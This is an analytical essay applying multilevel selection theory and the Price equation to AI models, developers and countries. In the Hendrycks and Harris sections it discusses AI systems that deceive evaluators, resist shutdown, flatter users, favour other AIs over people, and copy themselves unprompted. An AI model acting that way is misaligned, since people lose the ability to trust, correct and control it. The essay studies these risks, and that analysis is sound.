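# Conflicts between levels of selection in AI development

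## What levels of selection are and how they come into conflict

Suppose an AI company holds back a model for three more months of safety testing, while its rivals release theirs at once and win some of its customers. The tests prevent an accident that would have turned the public against AI products, so every company benefits, but only the one that ran the tests loses customers for it. If this happens year after year, a shrinking share of the industry tests carefully, even if an industry of careful companies would have grown faster than an industry of careless ones.

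Evolutionary biologists call a kind of unit, such as a cell, an animal or a herd, a level of selection when units of that kind grow or multiply at different rates because of their traits. Multilevel selection acts on units and on the groups that contain them at the same time, and the levels conflict when a trait gains share at one and loses share at another. For example, careful testing loses share among companies in a single industry, but it could gain share among national industries if several competed. Multilevel selection theory does not require genes, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI models and the developers (companies and laboratories) that train them.

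### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The members of a population vary in their traits. Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness is also heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. The population will change as long as all three conditions hold.

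Lewontin's conditions do not include a specific mechanism of inheritance or scarcity, and both omissions matter for AI. Inheritance requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, which culture can supply as well as genes can. Selection can also occur without scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, a careful developer's revenue could rise every year in a booming market while its share of that market fell.

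Lewontin then replaced "individual" with "population" in the list. Populations differ in their make-up, some last longer or send out more colonies than others, and colonies resemble the population they came from, so the conditions can hold for groups too. They can also hold at several levels at once, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. His best example is the *t* gene in house mice. A male with one copy passes it on in about 85% of his effective sperm, instead of the usual half, but a male with two copies is sterile. Because one or two males dominate each small group of mice, a group sometimes ends up with only sterile males and dies out. Selection therefore favors the gene among sperm but acts against it among individual mice and among groups, and its frequency in the species depends on all three levels.

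Selection need not be equally strong at every level. It works faster on units that copy themselves faithfully and turn over quickly. Groups usually copy themselves less faithfully and turn over more slowly than their members, so Lewontin expected selection between groups to be weaker in most cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates several questions that biologists have run together, including which unit selection acts on, which unit ends up with adaptations (traits that look engineered for a purpose), and who benefits in the long run. Lewontin's conditions address only the first. A developer could meet every condition without being well designed for its own survival or for anyone else's good.

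### Altruists and free riders

In this theory, an organism is altruistic when its behaviour lowers its own fitness and raises that of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that this definition does not depend on intentions. An animal's fitness is its expected number of offspring. For a unit in AI development, the nearest counterpart is its growth factor over some period, counted in use, revenue, copies or offspring organisations. One has to specify which, because they can grow at different rates. A company that tests its models only because it fears bad press is an evolutionary altruist if the testing slows its growth and helps its rivals, while a company that tests for moral reasons and grows faster as a result is not.

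A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call warns the others but draws the predator's attention to itself. A silent monkey benefits from the warning without taking that risk. Such free riders should leave more offspring than callers in any group that contains both, so calling should disappear.

In *Levels of Selection* (1989), the biologist David Sloan Wilson uses a simple model to show why altruism can disappear within a group. In a group of *N* animals, a share *p* are altruists. Each altruist gives one randomly chosen companion *b* extra offspring and has *c* fewer itself. Without altruism, every animal would have *X* offspring. On average, an altruist has X − c + b(Np − 1)/(N − 1) offspring and a selfish animal has X + bNp/(N − 1). The selfish animal therefore has c + b/(N − 1) more, whatever the share of altruists. With N = 100, X = 10, b = 5 and c = 1, a group that starts half altruist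 has 47.8% altruists a generation later, and the share keeps falling until none remain.

If two such groups start with 20% and 80% altruists, the altruists' share falls in both, to 18.4% and 78.7%. But the group with more altruists produces 1,320 offspring and the other produces 1,080, so the altruists' share of the combined population rises from 50% to 51.6%.

According to Wilson, this result requires more than one group. The groups must differ in their share of altruists, and those with more altruists must be more productive by enough to outweigh the altruists' losses within each group. He added in a footnote that the groups must also mix from time to time or compete to found new ones. If they stay isolated, the altruists' overall gain is temporary, because they keep declining within each group until they are gone.

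The myxoma virus, which Australia introduced to control rabbits, seems to have met these requirements. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within years, virus taken from the wild had become milder, even in laboratory rabbits with no acquired resistance. Lewontin explained this by treating each infected rabbit as a group of viruses. Mild strains have no advantage inside a rabbit, but mosquitoes carry the virus and do not bite dead rabbits, so when a strain kills its rabbit quickly, the whole group has less time to spread before it dies with the rabbit.

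*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) simulates a conflict with the same structure, in which people can use AI to complement their own skill or to substitute for it. Substitution gives the higher average payoff in each generation, and it takes over when selection acts only on individuals. Complementary use is better for the group, but it spreads only when groups also compete.

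### The dispute over group selection

Biologists argued over this for decades. In 1962 V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own numbers to avoid exhausting their food. Wilson and Wilson (2008), in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, fault him for assuming, without checking any particular case, that selection between groups would usually prevail. George C. Williams replied in 1966, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, that traits that serve the group can evolve only through selection between groups, and that such selection is almost always too weak to matter. Most of the field accepted both claims, partly because the theory of kin selection explained much apparent altruism as help to relatives who carry the same genes. Interest in group selection revived in the 1970s, and Wilson and Sober (1994), in *Reintroducing group selection to the human behavioral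 sciences*, argued that groups can be "vehicles" of selection just as organisms can, and that kin selection is a special case of group selection. Many theorists now regard the newer group selection models as mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most if not all cases, so the dispute continues but is now more about how to account for selection. David Sloan Wilson (2024), in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, keeps Williams's first claim, which is theoretical, and drops the second, which is empirical. He extends the first to any number of levels, arguing that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine it.

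Wilson has taken one side in this dispute for most of his career, and his view that selection between groups is often strong remains open to challenge. The rule is less disputable because he took it from the other side's best-known book. Under the rule, the strength of selection at each level still has to be measured case by case.

### Two ways for a group to succeed

"The group does better" can mean two things, and Richard Michod sets out the usual labels for them in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*. In MLS1 (multilevel selection of type 1), one counts individuals, and a group succeeds by contributing many of them to the next generation. Of Wilson's two groups, for example, the one with 1,320 offspring does better. In MLS2, one counts groups, and a group succeeds by founding new groups. A multicellular animal, for example, succeeds by having many young, regardless of how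 many cells it contains.

An AI developer can rank very high on one of the two measures and very low on the other. A very large company may account for a third of all AI use and never give rise to another company, while a small laboratory's staff may leave for several new companies that keep its practices.

Michod describes the evolution of multicellular life as a transition from MLS1 to MLS2. Groups of cells evolved ways to suppress competition among their members, such as policing by other cells and a separate line of reproductive cells, and a group's fitness was no longer the average fitness of its cells. An AI developer has similar power over its models because its staff decide which versions to keep. That power is incomplete when users' reactions influence the decision, as they did with a flattering ChatGPT update in 2025.

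### The levels in AI development

A model version is one trained variant of an AI model that a developer can release, keep, copy or drop. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as inheritance from a parent. Selection is based on benchmark scores, because models that score well are used more and so leave more descendants. One level up, *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies multilevel selection to firms that have both people and AI agents as members. The same approach can extend to countries and to the world.

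| Level | What grows | What passes on | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Use, copies, later versions built on them | Weights (the numbers that training sets), training data, design | The developer's staff, through tests and release decisions; users, through what they prefer |
| Developers | Revenue, use, new companies that former staff found | Policies, working habits, code, and the people who carry them | Customers, investors and recruits; governments, through contracts and law |
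| Countries | Economic output, military strength, influence on other countries | Laws, institutions, industrial policy | Nobody in particular: trade, migration, war and imitation do the work |
| The world | Nothing that could outgrow a rival, since there is one world | Institutions last, but no second world copies them | Nobody |

How well these entries meet Lewontin's conditions is debatable. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) argues that AI systems increasingly do. Developers replace model versions within months, while companies tend to last for years and countries for generations, so by Lewontin's reasoning about turnover, selection should act fastest at the top of the table. A country can also change quickly without selection, as when its parliament passes new laws within a few months. No country outgrows another in that case, and the Price equation, a mathematical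 identity for changes in a population's average trait, counts such changes separately from selection.

The bottom row differs from the others because there is only one world. Without variation among worlds, Lewontin's conditions for selection are not met. More generally, Wilson argues that cooperation between groups would need selection among groups of groups. It seems to follow that no selection process favours a trait of AI systems because it is good for the world as a whole. Such a trait can still spread if selection at a lower level also favours it or if people deliberately agree on it.

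### Where the benefit of a safety measure lands

Whether a costly safety measure puts levels of selection in conflict depends largely on who gets the benefit. Two terms from economics help describe this. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people not involved in it and that prices don't reflect. A public good is something that everyone can use without paying and that one person can use without leaving less for others.

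Sometimes the developer that pays for a precaution also benefits from it. If testing catches a fault that would have driven away the developer's own customers, selection between developers favours testing, provided the losses would have come soon enough to matter. Such cases may be more common than they seem. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, whereas a nuclear power has less to fear from accidents with its own arsenal. Private risk is not the only influence on behaviour, however. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe behaviour was lower where the private risk was highest, but the estimates of that effect are imprecise, and being behind in the race pushed players towards unsafe behaviour.

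In the opening example, the benefit reaches all developers. Public trust in AI products is a public good for the industry. Rivals benefit from it as much as the company that paid for it, so the company gains no relative growth from the benefit and is left with the cost. Wilson (2017), in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, notes that even a public good that costs its provider nothing is only neutral within the group. If there is a cost, the provider loses share. Providing such a good is evolutionary altruism in the strict sense, and competition between whole industries could in principle still favor it.

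It could not save a measure whose benefit goes to the public. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse all help with making dangerous pathogens, and loses some legitimate biology customers as a result. The people who would otherwise have fallen ill are mostly neither its customers nor its competitors. The benefit is an externality, so no other developer grows because of it, and an industry of such developers would not outgrow a careless one. The country is the smallest unit in the table that contains both the developer and the people it protects, and even the country gets only part of the benefit if the disease crosses borders.

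Laws and rules can change these positions. A liability law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause lets them benefit from avoiding it. A safety rule that binds every developer removes the free rider's advantage. Wilson and Sober described human institutions as structures that reduce differences in fitness within a group and so leave selection to act between groups.

### Levels that agree, and levels that do harm

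Levels of selection do not normally conflict. A single behaviour can help both the individual that performs it and the rest of its group. Michod traces conflict to interactions between individuals. If an animal's fitness does not depend on what its companions do, any trait that spreads within a group also raises the group's average fitness. A herd with many fast deer escapes predators better than a herd with few, simply because each fast deer is better at escaping. Likewise, a model version that writes better code can win users from the developer's other versions and also bring the developer new business. That growth is not evidence of selection for anything the developer does as a group.

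The higher level is not better by definition. Selection between groups can produce cooperation within them, but Wilson points out that it can also produce warfare between them. Rivalry between countries, for example, might favour the one whose developers pool their best work on autonomous weapons, and their cooperation would endanger everyone else. Selection at a lower level can benefit the people affected. When users abandon a model version that manipulates them into spending more, they select against a trait that would have raised its developer's revenue.

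## Whether AI development is a selection process at all

AI companies redesign their products on purpose, so "selection" might be only a figure of speech for what they do. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made the fullest case that it is more than that. His two premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

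### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, such as its code or design, often at the expense of others. Selfishness in this sense, like evolutionary altruism, requires no intention. A program that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish, and so does a companion chatbot charming enough that users would protest its deletion. The term therefore covers much ordinary commercial success as well as the conduct that worries him most, such as deceiving people and resisting shutdown.

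He starts with Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. They resemble their predecessors because developers build on earlier versions, and reuse old datasets, designs and training environments even when they train a model from scratch. They also spread at different rates. Systems gain users by being useful or by only seeming useful, and a system that a company relies on every day is harder to switch off than one it could easily do without.

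People still decide which systems to keep, but Hendrycks expects competition to leave them little choice. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its own agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options and will tend to win business, so other companies have to do the same or shrink. Hendrycks therefore sees little point in separating artificial selection by people from natural selection, since someone who picks the more competitive system is picking what natural selection would have favoured anyway.

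His evidence is the history of the field. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself, and people understand much less of how it chooses its moves. Language models then picked up abilities that their developers had not planned. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but not that developers of transparent systems lost market share to developers of opaque ones. The same change would have happened if every developer had switched methods at once and kept its place in the market.

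Hendrycks then asks whether the processes that make some animals altruistic could protect people. He expects reciprocity, in which one individual helps another and is later repaid, to last only while AI systems can still gain from people. Next he considers kin selection. According to Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help others spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the helper and *r* is their relatedness. People carry almost none of the information that an AI system would pass on, so *r* is close to zero and the system gains nothing by helping them. AI systems could be closely related to each other, however, so kin selection might make them favour their own kind over us. (Hendrycks words the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.)

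He expects no more from group selection, because a mixed group of people and AI systems will lose to a group of AI systems alone unless the people contribute something. Like Wilson, he warns that selection between groups can make groups hostile to outsiders, and he thinks AI systems are more likely to treat each other as insiders than to treat people that way.

These arguments apply mainly to a future in which people have little left to offer. At present, people pay for AI systems, supply the computers and decide what runs on them, so a group that excluded people would do worse. In addition, Hendrycks is discussing groups of AI agents. If the group is instead a developer, selection between groups can favour whatever customers reward, including being treated well.

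### Wild animals and domestic ones

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but think this settles very little, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which compares evolving populations along several dimensions. In the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, offspring are faithful copies with occasional small changes, small changes tend to have small effects on fitness, and success depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. Other populations meet the conditions only marginally, such as empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing.

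AI development differs greatly from the clearest cases of selection. Engineers make large changes at once and have some idea of their effects. Companies borrow from competitors as well as from their own earlier products. Above all, people choose which systems survive, and for Boudry and Friederich this makes AI systems more like domestic animals than wild ones. The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds are gentle as a result. Lewontin's conditions hold for those dogs as well as for wolves, so meeting them does not show whether selection will produce selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and a narrower one, blind selection, to predict its effects.

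That criticism seems right, but domestication is less reassuring than it sounds. The critics themselves note that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and could breed AI weapons. Selection can also happen at a second level, among the breeders. If kennels that sell aggressive dogs outgrow kennels that sell gentle ones, the average dog becomes more aggressive, even though every breeder chose every litter deliberately. Likewise, a developer could have full control over its model versions while nobody controls which developers prosper.

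Boudry and Friederich answer this kind of worry by pointing to aviation, which became safer under competition. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But airline passengers bear the risk of a crash themselves, and they can choose another airline. When an AI product endangers people who aren't its customers, safety would depend on regulation and liability law, which Boudry and Friederich also credit for the safety of older technologies.

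The dispute continued in 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a warning about AI systems that can evolve. According to The Living Library's summary, *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry objected that all present systems fit the breeder scenario. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three answered that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. They conceded that this ability did not come from evolution, but said it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

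Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He adds that a deployed model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. That claim is too strong, because if users prefer a version that misleads them pleasantly, and the developer keeps the versions users prefer, misleading people helps that version spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make the more practical complaint that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

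### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objected instead that Hendrycks drew extreme conclusions from verbal argument, although evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. He wanted a model that assumes people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and can use incentives to make those systems serve them, much as employers do with staff.

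Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, has since built a model that meets the first request. In it, each AI program designs its own successors, and people decide how much computing power the successors get. That allocation is the program's fitness. Fitness need not rise over time. It falls, for example, if every program designs only one successor and each successor is worse than the last, because selection then has no competing designs to act on. Harris proves that average fitness does approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that keeps copying itself unchanged. Locked copies keep good designs from disappearing while other programs change.

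Human control over fitness does not guarantee a good result in this model. If a program gains fitness by deceiving human evaluators as well as through real ability, evolution favours both. Harris suggests that people could reduce the risk by allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of their own impressions. So Cowen was right to ask for the assumption that people keep what pleases them, but that assumption supports less optimism than he drew from it. The model covers one population of programs and has no competing developers.

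*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a second model, which compares how quickly a population adapts to a changed environment under three processes. Under purely Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, so the population adapts only as members who already behave well become common. This can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. If individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, adaptation no longer depends on those members. It is faster still if individuals can also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. But if the measure of "best" is wrong, generating more variants only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection on real outcomes eventually corrects the population's behaviour, though perhaps slowly.

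If deliberate redesign is usually this much faster than selection, a change in AI systems is weak evidence of selection on its own. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the mix of AI systems would not change at once if people lost control of it. Because selection is slow, good behaviour soon afterwards would not show what selection would sustain.

### Training, fear of rivals and selection

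Developers train a model by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights step by step to reduce its errors. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares this process to the development of a single organism. It compares evolution to the choices of developers, consumers and regulators, which determine whether a model gets used, copied or banned. On this analogy, training changes a single unit, and selection begins when a developer has several versions and keeps some of them, or when users move from one version to another. The report also calls gradient descent a "selection pressure", however, which blurs the distinction.

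The report also distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing can adapt. The difference matters for Hendrycks's argument. A developer that cuts its testing because it fears a rival is responding to competition, and average testing falls even if no developer has gained or lost market share. A credible promise that the rival will wait too could reverse that decision within days, but it would not bring back careful developers that had already lost most of the market.

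Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, rejects the biological vocabulary altogether. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), she argues that people are responsible for what they engineer in a way that they are not for true evolution. This is a good reason not to excuse a company's decisions as products of evolution, but it does not show that the conditions for selection are absent, since dog breeders are responsible for their dogs and still select them.

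### How well model versions qualify

Model versions meet Lewontin's conditions more clearly than any other level. They vary, and their use grows at very different rates. Inheritance is less straightforward. A copy of a model's weights is exact, and a fine-tuned version keeps much of what its parent had learned, but a model trained from scratch inherits only data, designs and methods. Harris expects that when AI systems design their own successors, the successors may have little in common with their predecessors after a single generation.

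Fidelity can also differ from trait to trait. A developer may carry a model's coding skill over to the next version but remove its habit of flattering users. Animal breeders calculate how much selection changes a trait with the equation *R* = *h*²*S*, where *S* is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, *h*² is the share of that difference that offspring inherit, and *R* is the resulting change. If the versions a developer keeps are 10 points more flattering than average on some scale, and successors keep half of that difference, the next generation will be 5 points more flattering than the previous average. If the developer trains the flattery out of the successors, selection has no lasting effect on it.

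Chance plays a fairly small part in selection among model versions. A developer can compare two versions on thousands of tasks or with very large numbers of users, and so can reliably detect even a slight preference. Selection at this level can therefore be strong, and it works mostly as domestication.

### What copying does to differences between developers

Selection between developers requires lasting differences between them, and copying reduces those differences. Suppose one developer runs a long safety test on 80% of its models and another developer runs it on 20%, and each year copying moves both a tenth of the way towards their average. After ten years the gap has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 21. If a developer's growth rises or falls in proportion to its testing, the effect of selection between the two is proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to about an eighth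 of its original size. In biology, migration between groups of animals reduces the differences between groups in the same way.

Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of inheritance, while Boudry and Friederich think that heavy copying across lineages weakens natural selection. Both are right, Hendrycks about practices and Boudry and Friederich about developers. A practice that rivals imitate can spread through the whole industry, but the developer that invented it need not grow. Once every developer has the practice, competition between them can no longer favour or disfavour it.

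Boudry and Friederich offer no data on how much AI companies copy each other, and the amount probably depends on what is being copied. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of another model, which may belong to a competitor. This passes on skills and manners that show in the outputs, but not three months of testing before release or a policy of delaying risky products. A rival can therefore copy the results of careful work without adopting the practices behind it. Developers might end up with very similar models but different safety practices, and selection could still act on those differences.

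### Whether a handful of developers is enough

Theorists generally accept Lewontin's conditions as a fair summary of natural selection. According to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), most challenges to their generality concern genetic drift, or change through chance. Chance matters most in small populations, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that only well-resourced organisations will build the most advanced models, although it notes that newcomers have recently done so more cheaply.

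An example with invented numbers shows how serious the problem is. Suppose there are five developers and only one tests carefully. Testing slows its growth by 5 percentage points a year, while each developer's annual growth also varies by chance, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of about 30 points. After ten years, the careful developer would still have outgrown the average of its four rivals about 32% of the time. If there were 500 developers and 100 were careful, the careful ones would almost never be ahead on average after ten years. Selection is equally strong in both cases, but with five developers, chance often hides or reverses its effect.

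But if careful testing had a large effect, reducing growth by 30 percentage points a year, the one careful developer out of five would have less than a 1 in 400 chance of being ahead after a decade. Real figures would have to come from the industry. Hendrycks accepts that selection could be weak if adaptation were slow, there were few different agents or there were little competition. He was writing about AI agents, which are unlikely to be few, but there are only a few frontier developers.

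Developers are therefore a marginal case in Godfrey-Smith's sense. They differ, keep many of their habits from year to year and grow at different rates. But like empires, they seldom reproduce, although former staff sometimes start new laboratories. Selection between developers probably occurs where a practice greatly affects growth and rivals do not copy it. For practices with small effects, a few years of market-share data would provide very little evidence for or against selection.

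The case for selection among countries is even weaker. Few of them have a frontier developer, their growth depends on many things besides AI, and governments copy each other's laws. A country's AI policy could eventually affect its wealth or power enough for selection to matter, but over the next few decades imitation and deliberate decisions are likely to change national policies much faster than selection does.

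## Splitting a change in safety into selection within and between developers

The AI products people use can become more careful on average because users move to a developer's more careful versions, because careful developers outgrow careless ones, or because developers make existing products more careful. The Price equation separates and measures these three causes. George Price published it in 1970 and soon extended it to groups.

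### An example with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have 100 units of use, where a unit might be a million conversations a day. Each unit runs on either a careful or a careless model version. Careful versions handle 80 of A's units and 20 of B's.

Over one period, every unit grows by a factor with a baseline of 1. A reputation for care attracts customers to all of a developer's products, which adds 1.0 times the developer's careful share to their growth factors. Careful versions have a factor 0.2 lower than careless ones because they turn down some work that careless ones would do. The growth factors in A are therefore 1.8 for careless use and 1.6 for careful use. In B they are 1.2 and 1.0.

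| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful use | 80 → 128 | 20 → 20 | 100 → 148 |
| Careless use | 20 → 36 | 80 → 96 | 100 → 132 |
| All use | 100 → 164 | 100 → 116 | 200 → 280 |
| Careful share | 80% → 78.0% | 20% → 17.2% | 50% → 52.9% |

Careful use loses share inside both developers but gains share overall, because A is mostly careful and grows much faster than B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Cooperation in microbial communities and their biotechnological applications* illustrates it with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the early 1970s. The university accepted 44% of men's applications and 35% of women's, which looked like bias against women. But women had applied more often to the most competitive departments, and the apparent bias disappeared when applicants were compared within each department.

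The combined figures were misleading at Berkeley, but in the AI example both sets of figures are useful. The public can learn from the overall share how much of the AI in use is careful, and each developer's staff can learn from the share inside their company which of their versions are gaining share.

### Deriving the equation

Let *z* be a unit's trait value, which is 1 if the unit is careful and 0 if it is careless. The average of *z*, written *z̄*, is the careful share. Let *w* be the unit's fitness, the factor by which its use grows over the period, and let *w̄* be the average fitness. The use that grew from the unit has trait value *z′* at the end of the period, and Δz = z′ − z.

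By the end of the period, each original unit has become *w* units with trait value *z′*. The new average trait is the total of *wz′* divided by the total of *w*. Writing E for an average over all the original units, this is E(wz′)/w̄. Multiplying by *w̄* and replacing *z′* with z + Δz gives

w̄ × new average = E(wz) + E(wΔz).

Now subtract *w̄* times the old average from both sides:

w̄Δz̄ = [E(wz) − w̄z̄] + E(wΔz).

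The part in square brackets is the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is positive when units with more of the trait tend to grow faster. So

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

This is the Price equation for one level. The covariance is the change due to selection, and E(wΔz) is transmission change, which comes from changes to the units themselves. The derivation uses only definitions and algebra, so Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, values the equation mainly as a general definition of selection rather than as a way to predict change.

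To add developers, let *W* be a developer's average fitness and *Z* its careful share. A unit can differ from the industry average because its developer does, because the unit differs from the rest of its developer, or both. When one multiplies these differences out to get the covariance, the products that mix the two kinds cancel, because differences from a developer's own average add up to zero. This leaves

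w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Covₖ(w, z)] + E(wΔz),

where Covₖ is the covariance among the units inside developer *k*.

- Cov(W, Z) is between-developer selection. It is positive when developers with a larger careful share grow faster.
- E[Covₖ(w, z)] is within-developer selection. It is negative when careful units usually grow more slowly than careless ones at the same developer.
- E(wΔz) is transmission change, as before.

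In the example, A's growth factor is 1.64 and B's is 1.16, so the average is 1.4. A is 0.24 above average in growth and 0.3 above average in careful share, and B is below average by the same amounts. The between term is therefore 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072. Within each developer, the growth factor of careful units is 0.2 lower than that of the other units. The variance of *z* is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within term is −0.2 × 0.16 = −0.032. No unit changes its trait, so the transmission term is zero. The total is 0.040, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 1.4 gives 0.029, which is the rise in the careful share from 50% to 52.9%.

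The averages have to give larger developers more weight, or the parts will not add up exactly to the whole. A and B start out equal, but A has 59% of all use by the second period, so it should count for 59% of that period's average. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies the same split to rules for harvesting and monitoring shared resources, and weights groups by size for the same reason.

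Price and the biologist W. D. Hamilton noticed that one can expand the equation repeatedly for groups inside larger groups, according to *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012). For AI, one could split the between-developer term into selection between developers in the same country and selection between countries. *From Firms to Computation* writes out the two-level split for economic organisations and uses it as the basis for an extended equation.

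### How much developers must differ

The example also gives a general condition for careful use to spread. Let *b* be the benefit that a fully careful developer brings to each of its units (1.0 in the example) and *c* the cost to a careful unit (0.2). A developer's growth factor is then 1 + (b − c)Z. The between term is (b − c) times the variance of the careful share between developers, which is 0.3² = 0.09. The within term is −c times the variance inside developers, which is 0.16. These two variances add up to the total variance of the trait, 0.25. Adding the terms shows that careful use gains share when *b* times the between-developer variance exceeds *c* times the total variance, or

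bF > c,

where *F* is the between-developer part of the trait's variance divided by the total. Here F = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, so the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.2.

*F* is 1 if every developer is either entirely careful or entirely careless, and 0 if all developers have the same mix. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, interprets this ratio as the weight on selection between groups, and 1 − *F* as the weight on selection within them.

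Even a large benefit won't make careful use spread if developers are too similar. If the benefit were five times the cost, but A started 70% careful and B 30%, *F* would be 0.16 and careful use would fall from 50% to 49.3%. At this ratio of benefit to cost, with two equal developers averaging 50%, careful use stops spreading once the gap between them falls below about 45 percentage points. Copying between developers makes this more likely because it narrows the gap.

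Selection changes *F* too. If the same growth rules applied in every period, without any copying, careful use would rise to about 60% in the fifth period and then start to fall. By then A would have 86% of all use, so little of the variance would be between developers, and careful versions would still be losing share inside A. This is the temporary gain that Wilson described for groups that stay isolated.

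### Hamilton's rule and kin selection

The condition *bF* > *c* has the same form as Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, with *F* in place of relatedness. Relatedness here is a statistical association and does not require common ancestry. In the example, the average careful unit belongs to a developer that is 68% careful, and the average careless unit to one that is 32% careful. The difference, 36 percentage points, is *F*. Careful units therefore gain 0.36 more from their developers' reputations than careless units do, but lose 0.2 by being careful. Their average growth factor is 1.48, compared with 1.32 for careless units.

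Hendrycks applied Hamilton's rule to AI systems and people, and put the relatedness between them close to zero. In this example, *r* is the relatedness between model versions at the same developer, which can be large even if the relatedness between AI systems and people is zero.

Because both calculations start from the same covariance, Gardner concludes that kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of one process, and that biologists' long dispute was "largely over nothing". Most specialists are more guarded. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of group and multilevel selection. Of the 68 that discussed whether the two approaches are equivalent, 12 accepted the equivalence without qualification, 3 rejected it, and 53 qualified it, for example by arguing that the two can agree mathematically while giving different causal explanations.

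For AI developers, the choice between the two calculations is mostly a matter of convenience. The multilevel version uses each developer's growth and share of careful units, which outsiders can observe more easily than the average surroundings of a careful unit.

### When rivals share the benefit

Now suppose customers cannot tell which developer is careful, so careful products raise trust in AI generally. Each unit's growth factor rises by 1.0 times the industry's careful share of 0.5, and being careful still lowers a unit's growth factor by 0.2. The total benefit is the same as before, and total use still grows from 200 to 280. But A grows to 134 while B grows to 146, and careful use falls from 50% to 46.4% of the total.

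Both selection terms are negative. The within term is still −0.032, and the between term has fallen from 0.072 to −0.018. Every unit receives the same 0.5 from the industry's reputation, so the benefit no longer affects which developer grows faster. Being careful still reduces a unit's growth, and more of A's units are careful, so A grows more slowly.

In this case, competition between developers cannot make the careful share rise, however large the benefit *b* is. If *b* were 10 instead of 1, the two terms would still add up to −0.05. The careful share would fall more slowly, because the same loss would be spread over a faster-growing industry. Greater differences between developers would not make it rise either. If one developer were entirely careful and the other entirely careless, the whole −0.05 would appear in the between term.

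Many real benefits probably lie between these extremes. If a fraction *s* of the benefit stays with the developer that provides it and everyone shares the rest, the condition becomes sbF > c. With the original numbers, *s* must exceed 0.2/0.36, or about 56%. Anything that helps customers tell careful developers from careless ones, such as published test results, would raise *s*.

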